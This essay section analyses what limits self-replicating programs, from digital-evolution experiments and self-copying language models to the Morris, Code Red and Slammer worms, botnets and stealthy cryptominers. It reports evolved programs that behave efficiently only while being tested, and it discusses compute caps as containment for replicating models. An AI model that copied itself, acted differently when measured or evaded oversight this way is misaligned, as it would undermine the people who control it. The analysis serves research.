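Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, charged for computation at one stage of a program's life and left copying free. They also began with random 32-byte Z80 programs, 524,288 of them, on 32 grids. Each grid had its own polynomial, and programs took a test in which they had to calculate its value for three inputs. A program that failed had a 0.3 probability of being selected to meet another program, which was its chance to reproduce. For a program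 that passed, the probability was

p = 1 − c × s/512

where s is the average number of steps it took, 512 is the maximum and c is the price of computation. At a price of 0.3, a program that used all 512 steps had a probability of 0.7, and one that stopped after 50 steps had about 0.97. At 0.7, the highest price in the experiment, a program that used every step did no better than one that failed.

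Programs tended to run for fewer steps when the compute penalty was higher (a rank correlation of −0.61 across 800 runs at eight penalty levels), because they evolved a HALT instruction that stopped them as soon as they had the answer. The penalty did not change the overall rate at which solutions emerged.

In a minority of runs, programs halted early only during the test, when the penalty on computation applied. During the test, one of the processor's registers held the input, which was non-zero 15 times out of 16. When two programs met, the register held zero. Some programs evolved to check this register, stopping early if it was non-zero and otherwise going on to copy themselves.

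Copying also came to use less of each program's memory. The first successful copiers moved their code two bytes at a time through a chain of instructions that filled all 32 bytes. As they spread, the number of solved tasks fell, because they had no room for anything else. Programs that used a block-copy instruction later replaced them. These programs needed only a few bytes for copying and could use the rest for calculation. They took over even without the test, because mutations broke them less often, but the test made the change much faster. When Cicala and colleagues removed the block-copy instructions, a compact loop that copied one byte at a time evolved instead.

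The compact copiers did not increase the population, because every program occupied 32 bytes no matter how it used them. In Tierra, where a shorter program left memory free for others, a similar reduction in code length had more than tripled the carrying capacity, K.

### Language models that train their offspring

A language model can reproduce by copying its file of weights or, with far more computation, by training a new model from scratch. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) describes tiny language models that reproduce by training. Each model has a genome, a short Python program that it writes out when prompted with "Let there be life!" A sandbox called the box runs the program, which creates an untrained network and trains it to repeat the genome's text. The box then prompts the new network. Because the box samples each byte from the network's predicted probabilities,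 a poorly trained network makes copying errors, which serve as mutations.

Claude Opus 5.5, a large language model from Anthropic, wrote the first genomes. One of them built a network with about 1.2 million parameters (learned numbers). In each of three generations, 14 or 15 of its 20 offspring were exact copies, and the rest did not work. To give evolution something to improve, Hintze then started a population of 100 from a deliberately bad copier, which had about 27,000 parameters and produced exact copies only 5.5% of the time.

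Every model in this population received the same compute budget. Its own training came out of the budget first, and the remainder paid for offspring:

k = floor((B − C) / R)

Here k is the number of offspring, B the compute budget, C the compute used to train the model itself and R a fixed amount deducted for each offspring. "Floor" means rounding down, and k is zero if C is greater than B. The unit is the TFLOP, a trillion floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The ancestor had B = 40, C = 15.6 and R = 1, so (40 − 15.6) / 1 = 24.4, which rounds down to 24 offspring. The box pooled the offspring of all the models and drew 100 at random for the next generation. Offspring that did not work could take up some of those places but had no offspring of their own.

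The population nearly died out in generations 1 to 3, when only 7 to 12 of the 100 models worked. By generation 16, the share of exact copies had risen from 5.5% to 92%. Two mutations accounted for the improvement. The first made the network slightly wider and let it train for longer, and the second made it learn faster. The table lists the ancestor and the models in which the two mutations appeared. Its last column is the budget of 40 TFLOP divided by the number of exact copies.

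| Generation | Training cost, C (TFLOP) | Offspring, k | Exact copies | Budget per exact copy (TFLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.6 | 24 | 2 | 20 |
| 2 | 18.5 | 21 | 12 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 14.5 | 25 | 21 | 1.9 |

The first mutation made training use more resources and left the model with fewer offspring, but the mutation spread because far more of those offspring were exact copies. After the second mutation, the same budget produced about ten times as many exact copies as it had for the ancestor, although training used almost as many resources as before. The resources used per copy have to include those used in failed attempts, and most of the ancestor's attempts failed.

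### Cheaper copies from the same budget

In a separate experiment, Hintze selected directly for copying that used less compute. This experiment followed a single line of descent instead of a population, continuing at each step with the fitter of two children. Fitness was A²/C, where A is the share of a model's offspring that worked and C is the compute used for training. Compute per copy fell from 60 TFLOP to 0.0026 TFLOP, a factor of about 23,000.

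Much of the model disappeared as it evolved, including its attention layer, which relates each piece of text to what came before. A network that only has to repeat one fixed text doesn't need this layer, because it can store which byte belongs at each position. The genome also carried an abridged short story that had no function. Two deletions cut the story from 2,141 bytes to 1,282, so every later copy used less of the budget.

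If programs evolve to need less compute per copy, the same budget supports more copies. A supply of 6,000 TFLOP would be enough to train 100 copies of the ancestor, or about 2.3 million copies of the descendant that needs the least training compute. If training compute were the limiting resource, an estimate of the carrying capacity K based on the ancestor would be too low by a factor of 23,000. A population growing exponentially would need another 14 or 15 doublings to reach the higher figure, and each doubling could take less time because each copy would need less training.

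The compute needed to produce offspring would soon become the limit, though. Under the rules of the population experiment, each offspring takes 1 TFLOP. On a budget of 40 TFLOP, a model that takes 60 TFLOP to train can't have any offspring, while one that takes 0.0026 TFLOP can have 39. Reducing training compute further would not add another.

The compute needed to make a copy also falls only if selection acts on it. In a third line of descent, Hintze selected models solely for their score in a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. The line reached a perfect score after 107 steps, which took 1.25 hours on one GPU. Early on, a mutation that often doubled the compute per copy, from 11.5 to 23.1 TFLOP, became established because compute use did not affect the score.

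The models did no harm and were confined to the box, which had no network access. But Hintze warns that someone could use the same method to evolve a small replicator that exploits a security weakness instead of catching blocks. Such a program would be harder to contain with a compute limit because copying it would take little compute, and it would not need general abilities to do damage.

### Selection for speed alone

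Selection for fast copying can also destroy a population. In an earlier experiment with 100 models, Hintze chose the parents of each generation in proportion to 1/C, the speed at which they trained, without checking whether their offspring worked. Eventually a mutation destroyed one model's genes, so it barely trained its network and was therefore extremely fast. In generation 17 it took 99 of the 100 parent places. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

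A fixed budget would have contained the damage by limiting the same mutant to at most 39 offspring. If the other 99 models had left about 24 each, the mutant's offspring would have made up less than 2% of the pool and disappeared after one generation. The line selected for A²/C did not collapse, because a model whose offspring never worked scored zero. Selection therefore safely reduced the resources used per copy only when it also depended on whether the copies worked.

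### The cost of copying a capable model

The tiny models had almost nothing to pass on except their genomes. To see what happens when a model must also pass on knowledge, Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B-Base, an open language model with 0.6 billion parameters. Its original training took on the order of 10²³ operations, several billion times as many as the ancestor of the evolving population needed. Repeating that training for every copy was infeasible, so the parent instead generated text, and its child trained on this text and on the genome.

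Teaching a child with 2 billion tokens (pieces of words) took about two days on a rented H200, a data-centre GPU, for $100 to $200. The child copied the genome well, but on seven benchmarks it recovered about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing. With 10 billion tokens, one child would take 10 to 16 days, and a population of 100 would take about four and a half years on one high-end consumer graphics card. These figures are for one generation, and Hintze expects each further generation to lose more.

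The 23,000-fold saving is unlikely here, because the tiny model achieved it by discarding everything it did not need to repeat its genome. Qwen3-0.6B is also too small to write a self-copying genome on its own, so Hintze had to train it to produce one. The smallest model that wrote a working genome in the tests had 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many. Hintze concludes that copying by teaching is not affordable for large models at present, although cheaper hardware and more efficient training could change this.

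Copying the weights avoids training, but an exact copy has no mutations, so its resource use cannot evolve. Hintze also tested tiny models whose genomes copied the weights and changed a few of them at random. At the highest of four mutation rates, most of the 100 populations died out as damage accumulated. Twelve survived because a mutation had disabled the line of code that made the changes, after which they copied themselves perfectly and stopped evolving.

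## Three internet worms: processor load, hosts and bandwidth as limits

In Tierra, Avida and Hintze's box, the experimenter decided how much memory or computation the programs had to share. A worm, a program that copies itself between computers over a network, runs into limits that nobody set for it. Copies of the Morris worm overloaded the processors of their host machines in 1988. Code Red ran out of vulnerable machines in 2001, and SQL Slammer filled the network links it spread through in 2003. None of the three contained code to destroy data, so much of the harm they did came from copying and the resources it used up.

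### The Morris worm: many copies on one machine

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a worm began to spread through the Internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers. It is named after Robert T. Morris, a Cornell graduate student whom the New York Times identified as its author within days. It ran only on Sun 3 and VAX computers using versions of Unix derived from Berkeley's. It got in through flaws in two common network programs, guessed passwords, and arrangements that let users of one machine log in to another without a password.

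Nothing stopped the worm from infecting a machine that already had a copy, and the design relied on extra copies quitting afterwards. Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, worked out the procedure from decompiled versions of the code. Each new copy tried to contact a copy already running on the same machine. If it found one, the two exchanged random numbers, and whether the sum was odd or even decided which would quit.

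This procedure failed in several ways. One copy in seven, chosen at random, skipped the check and never took part in the thinning. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, called these copies "immortal" and thought they were probably the main reason machines became overloaded. A machine in the physics department at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 infection attempts from Cornell between midnight and 7:30 a.m. If all had succeeded, about 32 of the copies would have been immortal by design.

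Other copies became immortal by accident. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), an MIT team's analysis of the worm, reports that this could happen when several copies reached a clean machine within 5 to 20 seconds of each other. Each looked for an existing copy, found none, and tried to become the one that later arrivals would contact. One succeeded, and the rest could no longer receive the signal to quit. The same could happen on a busy machine if the exchange of numbers timed out. Extra copies slowed the machine, which made them less likely to quit.

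A copy that lost the draw quit only after it had collected lists of machines and users to attack, tried the obvious passwords on every account, and tried ten words from its built-in dictionary. New copies could arrive in the meantime. After 12 hours, a copy erased its record of which machines it had already infected, so it might infect them again.

Spafford's 1988 report offers a further explanation, but a bug it also describes makes that explanation doubtful. Spafford thought the number of copies on a local network could grow exponentially, because a copy's main loop tried to infect a local machine if it failed to infect any distant one. But the routine it used to do this returned immediately whenever the target was on a directly connected network, so that routine never infected any local machines.

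### The exhausted processor as the damage

Each copy spent much of its processor time encrypting possible passwords and comparing the results with the machine's password file. It also slept for long periods, so a few copies did not slow a machine much, but dozens did. Unix normally lowers the priority of long-running processes, which should have favoured the users' own programs. But about every three minutes each copy forked and the original exited, leaving a child that started again at normal priority.

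The usual measure of this kind of congestion is the load average, roughly the number of processes ready to run and waiting for the processor. On a gateway, a machine that connects networks, it was normally below 10 outside working hours. Spafford compiled a chronology of the night from mail and other reports. The worm infected the University of Utah's gateway at 11:49 p.m. Eastern time, and the load average there reached 100 within an hour. It infected Princeton's main computer at 12:21 a.m., where the load average reached 68 and the machine crashed. At Purdue the machines were so overloaded at 7:30 a.m. that Spafford could not read his mail, which included a warning about the worm. He thought the problem was a recurring hardware fault and asked for a restart.

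As with a fork bomb, processor time ran short well before machines ran out of room for more copies. Dozens of copies were enough to harm a machine. Some machines later failed completely because they had used up their swap space (disk space that serves as extra memory) or the table in which the system lists its processes, but by then they had long been useless to their owners. In the litellm incident, it took thousands of processes to freeze a computer, but modern computers are far faster.

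The worm did not interfere with any files except its own, and it sent nothing back to its author. The damage was the lost processor time and the days people spent removing the worm. It also used up processor time on machines of other makes, because it tried to link its program files there before it could detect that the result would not run.

### How many machines the Morris worm reached

Nobody counted the machines that the worm infected. Eichin and Rochlis trace the figure of 6,000, which many accounts give, to a television interview on the evening of 3 November. Two MIT officials said that the Internet had 60,000 computers and estimated that 10% of the 2,000 at MIT were infected. Some reporters then applied the 10% to the whole Internet. Eichin and Rochlis call the original estimate "a pure guess".

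Spafford estimated that less than 5% of machines were infected, or under 3,000, but did not say how he arrived at the figure. Reports from single sites varied enormously. According to a message from Stanford, the worm had reached most of the campus's roughly 2,500 Unix machines. If that is right, Stanford alone would account for a large part of Spafford's maximum. At the research institute SRI, staff shut down more than 120 machines and found between a third and a half of them infected. None of the machines attacked at the University of Pennsylvania was susceptible, although its logs recorded 210 attempts in 12 hours. Because sites differed so much, a guess about one is little help in estimating the total, and the evidence supports no estimate more precise than "a few thousand".

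There is no measured doubling time either. If the worm reached 3,000 to 6,000 machines in its first 12 hours, it doubled 11.5 to 12.5 times, or about once an hour on average. The number of vulnerable Suns and VAXes is also unknown, so it is impossible to say how close the worm came to its carrying capacity, K, across the whole Internet.

### Code Red and the supply of vulnerable hosts

Records of Code Red are much better because researchers were already monitoring large blocks of unused internet addresses when it spread. A worm that picks addresses at random hits such a block in proportion to its size. One monitored block held 1/256 of all addresses.

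The Code Red worm attacked a flaw in IIS, Microsoft's web server software. Each copy ran about a hundred threads, or parallel strands of execution, and each thread picked an address, tried to connect and waited for an answer. Together, a copy's threads made roughly 11 probes per second. The first version, which appeared on 12 July 2001, spread slowly because its random number generator always started from the same value. Every copy worked through the same lists of addresses and mostly probed machines that earlier copies had already tried, so growth was linear. The second version, which began to spread on 19 July, used a different starting value in each copy. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and claffy, 2002) reports that this version infected 359,104 hosts in less than 14 hours. Both versions had essentially the same supply of vulnerable hosts, but copies of the first could not search it effectively.

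Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, derived the logistic equation from this method of searching. For a worm, N is the number of infected hosts, K is the number of vulnerable hosts, infected or not, and r is the number of hosts that one copy can find and infect per hour at the start. When a share N/K of the vulnerable hosts is already infected, the same share of the successful probes is wasted on them, and only 1 − N/K lead to a new infection. The copies do not slow each other down in any other way. The solution is

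N = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − T)))

where T is the time at which half the hosts are infected.

Staniford and colleagues fitted this curve to the number of probes that reached one organisation, the Chemical Abstracts Service, in each hour of 19 July. They found r = 1.8 per hour and a T equivalent to 16:54 UTC. The doubling time, ln 2 / r, is then about 23 minutes. Taking K as 360,000, just above the number of infected hosts that Moore, Shannon and claffy counted, gives the following curve:

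| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Infected hosts according to the equation | Share of K |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 50 | 0.01% |
| 14:00 | 1,900 | 0.5% |
| 16:00 | 59,000 | 17% |
| 18:00 | 316,000 | 88% |
| 20:00 | 359,000 | 99.6% |

The curve agrees well with other observations from that day. It traces back to a single infected host at about 9:50, and the monitors detected the new version at around 10:00. Moore and colleagues found exponential growth from 11:00 to 16:30. The equation predicts a maximum rate of rK/4, or 2,700 newly infected hosts a minute, at 16:54. The measured rate peaked at more than 2,000 a minute, but the best monitor stopped supplying data at about that time, so the true peak could have been higher.

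The worm stopped spreading at midnight UTC because its code contained a date check, which was meant to switch copies to flooding the White House website with traffic from the 20th of each month. By midnight, the worm had almost run out of new hosts. Staniford and colleagues observed that the number of copies had stopped growing a few hours earlier. Moore, Shannon and claffy thought the worm would still have infected some more hosts without the cutoff. Their count may also be low, because several machines on a private network can share one public address.

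### More vulnerable hosts, faster growth

A fork bomb takes slightly longer to reach a larger K. A worm that searches at random takes less time, because each probe is more likely to find a vulnerable host. If a copy makes s probes per hour, then

r = s × K / 2^32

where 2^32, about 4.3 billion, is the number of possible addresses. Ten times as many vulnerable hosts make r ten times as large. A worm like Code Red would infect half of 360,000 vulnerable hosts in about an eighth of the time that it would need to infect half of 36,000.

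The formula is better for comparing worms than for predicting exact rates. For 11 probes per second and 360,000 hosts, it gives 3.3 infections per hour, nearly twice the fitted value. Some of the probes may have been repeated attempts to reach the same address.

Running out of vulnerable hosts did no harm in itself, but it happened only after the worm had infected nearly every host it could. The harm from those infections depended on what the worm did next, and Code Red did little. In *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, Moore and Shannon (2001) reported no significant damage to the infected machines. The worm's probes did crash or restart printers, routers and modems with web interfaces, which it could not infect. At 11 probes per second each, 359,000 copies would have sent almost four million probes per second. Moore and colleagues cite an estimate that the epidemic, including later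 strains, cost more than $2.6 billion.

### SQL Slammer: an entire worm in one packet

Slammer, also called Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. It searched for hosts at random, as Code Red had done, but nearly a hundred times as fast. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that Slammer infected more than 90% of the vulnerable hosts within ten minutes.

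Slammer spread quickly because it could send itself without waiting for a reply. A Code Red thread had to request a connection and wait until the other machine answered or the attempt timed out. If the machine answered, the thread sent the worm, which was about 4,000 bytes long. Slammer was 376 bytes long and, with headers, fitted into a single 404-byte packet. It used UDP, a protocol that does not need a reply, so the same packet could both probe a machine and infect it. A copy could send these packets in a loop as fast as its machine and connection allowed.

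A packet of 404 bytes is 3,232 bits, so a connection of 100 megabits per second can carry

100,000,000 / 3,232 ≈ 31,000 packets per second.

Moore and colleagues observed one machine infected with Slammer sending as many as 26,000 probes a second, and estimated an average of 4,000 a second per copy in the early phase. A 4,000-byte program sent without waiting for replies could still have gone out about 3,000 times a second over a 100-megabit connection, compared with Code Red's 11 probes a second. Slammer's small size mattered mostly because it let the whole worm travel in one packet.

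Memory and disk space were never in short supply. The roughly 75,000 known copies of Slammer totalled 28 MB, less than 0.2% of the memory in the fork bomb example. A single 40 GB file of language model weights is about a hundred million times the size of Slammer's packet. Each copy, though tiny, used a great deal of bandwidth because it sent thousands of packets per second.

### Doubling times and saturated networks

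Moore and colleagues give a doubling time of 8.5 seconds (±1 second) for Slammer's first minute and 37 minutes for Code Red. Both figures appear to be 1/r, the time one copy takes to infect one more host, where r is about 7 infections per minute for Slammer and 1.6 per hour for Code Red. In the logistic equation, the population doubles sooner, after ln 2 / r, because each new copy starts infecting others immediately. On that basis, Slammer doubled about every 6 seconds and Code Red about every 26 minutes, close to the 23 minutes from Staniford's fit.

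After about three minutes, Slammer reached its maximum of more than 55 million scans per second across the Internet, or about 178 gigabits per second. At the early average of 4,000 scans per second per copy, some 14,000 copies would have been enough to produce that traffic. Large parts of the network were therefore full when the worm had perhaps a fifth of its final number of hosts. From then on, new copies largely competed with older ones for the same links. The logistic curve fits the data closely until the number of probes abruptly levels off.

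The shortage of bandwidth delayed Slammer by a few minutes but protected few machines. With r at 7 per minute and K at 75,000, the logistic equation gives about two minutes for the worm to infect 90% of the hosts, and Slammer took up to ten. A copy could survive on almost no bandwidth by sending fewer packets, so the shortage limited how fast the worm grew, but the number of vulnerable hosts still determined K.

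The monitors recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour, but the real number was higher. Mistakes in Slammer's random number generator made each copy cycle through only part of the address space, so some copies never probed a monitored block. Putting 7 infections per minute and 4,000 probes per second into the formula for r gives about 125,000 vulnerable hosts. This is a rough estimate, since the same formula was off by almost a factor of two for Code Red.

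### The harm from full links

Slammer did its harm by using up bandwidth, as the Morris worm had done by using up processor time. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) traced most of the disruption to infected machines inside the affected organisations. A single copy could usually send more data than its site's outgoing link could carry, which was enough to cut the site off from the Internet. The harm therefore began long before the Internet as a whole ran short of bandwidth.

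Routers and switches also crashed, probably because the flood of packets to ever-changing addresses exhausted their processors or memory. The disruption affected people who had never used the database software. Airlines cancelled flights, and failures hit part of Bank of America's cash machine network and data-entry terminals at the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. The networks of most companies that run the Internet's main long-distance links seem to have stayed stable.

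The article recommends that critical networks use fair queuing or similar techniques to stop a few machines from taking all the bandwidth. These techniques divide bandwidth much as an operating system divides processor time between control groups. They would protect other users of a shared link but would not remove any copies of the worm.

Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers, said in a statement from the San Diego Supercomputer Center that a slightly larger version of Slammer could have erased the infected machines' hard drives. Bandwidth would have done little to prevent this, because even doubling the packet size would only have halved the number of packets each link could carry.

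### The three worms compared

| | Morris worm | Code Red | SQL Slammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting resource | Processor time on each machine, then swap space or the process table | Vulnerable hosts | Bandwidth for the speed of growth, vulnerable hosts for the final size |
| Doubling time | Not measured, perhaps about an hour | 23 to 26 minutes (published as 37) | About 6 seconds (published as 8.5) |
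| Final size | Unknown, probably a few thousand machines | 359,104 hosts on 19 July 2001 | At least 74,856 hosts |
| Harm before the limit | Break-ins and guessed passwords | Crashed printers, routers and modems; hosts open to any code the author might have added | Hosts open to any code the author might have added |
| Harm from reaching the limit | Unusable or crashed computers, delayed mail | None | Sites cut off, network equipment crashed, flights and cash machines disrupted |

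The limits also applied at different scales. Processor time ran out machine by machine and bandwidth link by link, so the Morris worm and Slammer did serious harm in some places while still rare elsewhere. Code Red's limit applied to the whole Internet at once. A single figure for K would have been a useful forecast of the number of Code Red infections, but not of when Princeton's computer would crash or a site would lose its connection.

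### What scarcity stopped and what people stopped

People stopped the Morris worm, and the overload it caused both helped and hindered them. Overload did not stop the worm from spreading. The worm stayed in memory and deleted its files, so a crash or restart would clear a machine, but the next copy to arrive could infect it again. At Berkeley, Mike Karels and Phil Lapsley noticed an unusual load and discovered the worm shortly after it arrived at 10:04 p.m. Eichin and Rochlis considered the repeated infections critical to the worm's failure, because the high load led people to notice it and act against it. A version that ran only one copy per machine might have gone unnoticed for much longer, as the litellm malware might have without its accidental fork bomb.

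The defenders depended on the machines and networks that the worm was disrupting. An anonymous warning with three steps for stopping the worm went out at 3:34 a.m. on 3 November, but according to Spafford, overloaded machines and networks delayed it for well over 24 hours. The defenders also caused some of the delay themselves. Eichin and Rochlis found that the message had spent about 20 hours at a mail relay that was offline for most of the crisis. Disconnecting a site protected it but also blocked the instructions for repairing its machines and delayed mail for others.

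Berkeley's programmers had a partial remedy ready within 12 hours. They suggested fixing the mail program and renaming the compiler and linker, the tools the worm used to assemble itself on each new machine. Fixing the mail program alone did not work, and staff at Purdue found patched machines infected again that afternoon. Renaming the tools stopped the worm, as did creating a directory with the name the worm needed for its own file. Most machines were back on the network by 8 November, although analysts recorded a few more infection attempts until early December.

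People did little to limit the Code Red outbreak of 19 July. Some patched, restarted or isolated machines during the day, but most infected hosts stopped spreading the worm only in the last hour before midnight, when its date check took effect. Defenders blocked the planned attack on the White House website easily, because the worm targeted a fixed numerical address rather than the site's name.

Patching had more effect on the second outbreak, which began on 1 August with help from infected hosts whose clocks were wrong. The growth rate r fell to 0.7 per hour, so the infected population doubled about once an hour instead of every 23 minutes. Staniford and colleagues concluded that the number of vulnerable hosts was less than 40% of July's, or at most about 140,000. But Moore and colleagues counted about 275,000 infected addresses by the end of the day, 77% of the July total. They had also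 been testing 10,000 of the originally infected hosts each day, and only about 32% had the patch before the second outbreak. That would leave about 244,000 unpatched hosts, which is much closer to the count than to the estimate from r. Patching therefore probably explains only part of the slowdown.

Counting addresses can also exaggerate the size of an outbreak that lasts more than a day, because many internet providers give the same machine a new address from time to time. Between 2 and 16 August the monitors recorded two million addresses sending out Code Red, but never more than 143,000 in any ten-minute period. K refers to copies that exist at the same time, so it should not be compared with the running total of two million.

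Patching a machine against a worm that searches at random removes one possible victim and slightly slows every copy's search for others. Yet many owners of vulnerable machines patched them only after the worm returned in August, when the patched share rose from 32% to 64%.

Slammer spread too fast for anyone to stop it. Many network operators began to block its packets within an hour, which freed the clogged links, but the worm had infected almost all the hosts it could long before the first of them acted. Moore and colleagues conclude that filtering by people did nothing to limit the number of infected machines. Slammer was also unusually easy to filter, since its packets were easy to recognise and went to a port (a numbered entry point on a computer) that few essential services used. If it had attacked web servers, a similar filter might have done more harm than the worm by blocking ordinary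 traffic. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, and the worm infected fewer machines because some administrators had installed it.

Without the saturated links, the response would have been slower still. Moore and colleagues point out that a more sophisticated worm could have stopped sending packets after ten minutes and stayed on more than 75,000 machines, ready to do harm later. It might then have taken hours or days just to identify the attack, and many of the infected machines might never have been found. The year before, Staniford and colleagues had described a worm that spreads slowly and hides its copies in normal traffic, which they thought could arguably take over more than ten million hosts. Such a worm would still run out of vulnerable hosts eventually, but it would not reveal itself by overloading processors or network links.

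## Botnets and cryptocurrency miners that compete for the same machines

Code Red had almost no competition for vulnerable web servers on the day of its outbreak, but later malware has had to compete for machines. A botnet is a group of infected devices that one operator controls, and many botnets recruit from the same poorly secured routers, cameras and video recorders. Malware that mines cryptocurrency on other people's computers also competes, because two miners on one processor have to share its time. According to Trend Micro's *Worm War*, the botnet programs Mirai, Kaiten and Qbot kill rival malware already on a device and block further infections.

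### Competitive exclusion

Ecologists call the general principle competitive exclusion. Two populations that need the same limited resource cannot share it indefinitely, because even a small advantage compounds until one replaces the other.

Suppose that two botnets, with N₁ and N₂ devices, recruit from the same M vulnerable devices. Each copy in botnet 1 infects b₁ devices per day while nearly all are free, and restarts or repairs remove it at a rate of m₁ per day. Then

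dN₁/dt = N₁(b₁F − m₁), where F = 1 − (N₁ + N₂)/M

F is the share of vulnerable devices that neither botnet holds. Botnet 1 grows while F is above m₁/b₁, and botnet 2 grows while F is above m₂/b₂. The botnet with the lower threshold keeps growing until F is too low for the other to grow.

For example, suppose both botnets lose copies at a rate of 1 per day, with b₁ = 2 and b₂ = 1.5. To maintain its numbers, botnet 1 needs half the devices to be free and botnet 2 needs two thirds. Botnet 1 settles at half of M, which leaves too few free devices for botnet 2, so botnet 2 dies out.

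Deleting rivals can reverse this result, so that the slower botnet wins. *Adaptive Mitigation of Multi-Virus Propagation* (2016) distinguishes "co-existing" malware, which can share a host, from "competing" malware, which removes its rival. If botnet 2, the slower one, can take over botnet 1's devices as easily as free ones, it grows no matter how many devices botnet 1 holds. Botnet 1 dies out because takeovers and restarts together remove its copies faster than it can replace them. Botnet 2 settles at a third of M, so the total number of infected devices falls from a half to a third of M.

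These equations assume that both botnets can reach every device equally well. *Discrete-Time Two-Strain Epidemic Dynamics on Complex Networks* (2025) models hosts linked in networks, and its model also allows both strains to survive.

### Mirai's population over time

Mirai appeared on 1 August 2016 and at first doubled in size about every 75 minutes. Antonakakis, April and colleagues followed it for seven months by recording the probes that reached 4.7 million monitored addresses (*Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, 2017).

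| Time | Infected devices |
|---|---|
| After 1 minute | 834 |
| After 10 minutes | 11,000 |
| After 20 hours | 64,500 |
| September 2016 | 200,000 to 300,000 |
| End of November 2016 | 600,000 |
| End of February 2017 | About 100,000 |

From September on, these are counts of devices active at the same time. As with Code Red, the cumulative total of addresses was far higher, at 55.4 million over the seven months.

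The supply of vulnerable devices limited Mirai's spread. Mirai used very little bandwidth to spread, and most copies seemed to send less than 250 bytes of probes per second, about 6,000 times less than a copy of SQL Slammer. The number of infected devices peaked in November after one variant began to infect a new class of home routers, which raised the carrying capacity, K. K fell again when Deutsche Telekom and others patched their customers' routers. Network operators probably also caused much of the later decline in infections. Between September and February, the number of infected devices fell by 98.5% at Telefónica Colombia and by 90% at the Vietnamese provider VNPT.

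Mirai stayed only in a device's working memory, so a restart removed it. While running, it closed the routes other malware could use to get in, and a version from late September also aggressively killed rival malware. Its source code became public on 30 September, and other operators soon started their own botnets. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of control servers, the machines that send commands to the infected devices. They estimated each botnet's relative size from how often customers of one large American internet provider looked up the names of that botnet's servers. The original botnet was the largest until early October, and two newer ones took its place in the middle of the month. The largest botnet overall showed no sign of technical improvement, while one whose operators changed it rapidly ranked only 19th in size.

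### Exclusion on each device, coexistence across the Internet

By early 2018, at least 39 variants of Mirai were competing for devices. Griffioen (2022), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tracked them using 7,500 decoy devices and a flaw in Mirai's random number generator that revealed when each infection had begun. Each day, about 27,000 devices became infected and about as many became clean. Of the new infections, 88.5% were on devices that malware had exploited before, and Griffioen calls the contest "largely a zero-sum game".

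A variant usually kept rivals off a device it had infected. Only 8.9% of infected devices ever carried two variants at once, mostly because of a mistake in the code meant to lock rivals out. MASUTA and SORA, two variants in which this mistake had been corrected, never shared a device. No variant took over the whole population, partly because the variants were close copies of each other and so had similar values of m/b. When m/b is nearly the same for two botnets, one takes a very long time to exclude the other. Devices also restarted often, which made them available to rivals again. Some variants also infected devices that their rivals did not. When MASUTA's operators added an old model of video recorder to its targets, the botnet grew from 810 devices to 3,455 in one day, and nearly all of the new devices were in Vietnam.

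Two of Mirai's later descendants, Hajime and Mozi, barely competed with each other. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (Böck, Sundermann and colleagues, 2023) followed both for eight months from July 2022 and found only 611 possible takeovers. Hajime had about 14,000 active devices and Mozi about 17,000, and fewer than 1% of their addresses overlapped on any day. The two botnets mostly exploited different weaknesses, and therefore infected different devices, much as Chow's species in Avida lived on different resources. Because their populations add together, an estimate of K based on Hajime's targets alone would have missed more than half of the infected devices.

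Researchers disagree about whether such botnets can sustain themselves. Griffioen, in *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things*, concludes that Mirai and its variants would die out if their operators did not keep starting new infections from their own servers. The thesis cites a reproduction number of 1.0033 new infections per existing one, "barely enough" for survival. But any population that has settled at its carrying capacity has a reproduction number of about one, as the programs in Tierra's full memory did, so the figure is weak evidence of how the botnets would recover from losses. The sudden jumps in size that Griffioen observed are better evidence that operators were intervening. Hajime and Mozi are evidence that botnets can sustain themselves. Hajime had received no update since 2018, and police had arrested Mozi's operators in 2021, yet during Böck and colleagues'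 study Hajime had a net loss of only about 12 devices a day and Mozi about one.

### Miners that stop when the owner returns

Cryptocurrency mining repeats a calculation in the hope of a reward, so a miner's expected income is proportional to the processor time it gets. In a May 2026 report on a campaign against owners of powerful graphics cards, Microsoft (2026) nevertheless described malware that mines on stolen processors without using all the processor time available.

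The malware sends its operators the GPU's model, load and temperature, along with the time since the owner last touched the keyboard or mouse. Every five seconds it checks whether to pause mining, and it stops the miner if the computer is not idle, something else is using the GPU heavily, or certain programs are running. It also uses a system-wide lock to detect a copy that is already running, which prevents the build-up of copies that made the Morris worm conspicuous. Microsoft linked more than 150 web domains to the campaign but published no count of infected machines. It concluded that the operators wanted valuable machines rather than many machines. The number of copies is therefore a poor measure of the campaign's income or the electricity it wastes.

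Microsoft does not explain why the miner stops, but the likely reason is that a slow computer prompts its owner to investigate. Biologists describe a similar trade-off for parasites. A parasite that takes more from its host can reproduce faster, but it may leave fewer offspring in total if the host dies sooner.

For a miner, let u be the share of the processor it uses and m(u) the daily rate at which it gets removed. It lasts 1/m(u) days on average, so the total work it gets from one machine is

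u / m(u)

Suppose that a miner using a fraction u of the processor's capacity has a daily risk of removal m(u) = 0.01 + 0.09u², where the first term covers causes unrelated to load and the second covers the owner noticing. At full load the miner lasts 10 days on average and gets 10 days' worth of processor time. At a third of full load it lasts 50 days and gets nearly 17 days' worth, the most it can get. The lower load yields more because the risk of being noticed rises faster than the load. If the second term were 0.09u, in direct proportion to load, full load would be best.

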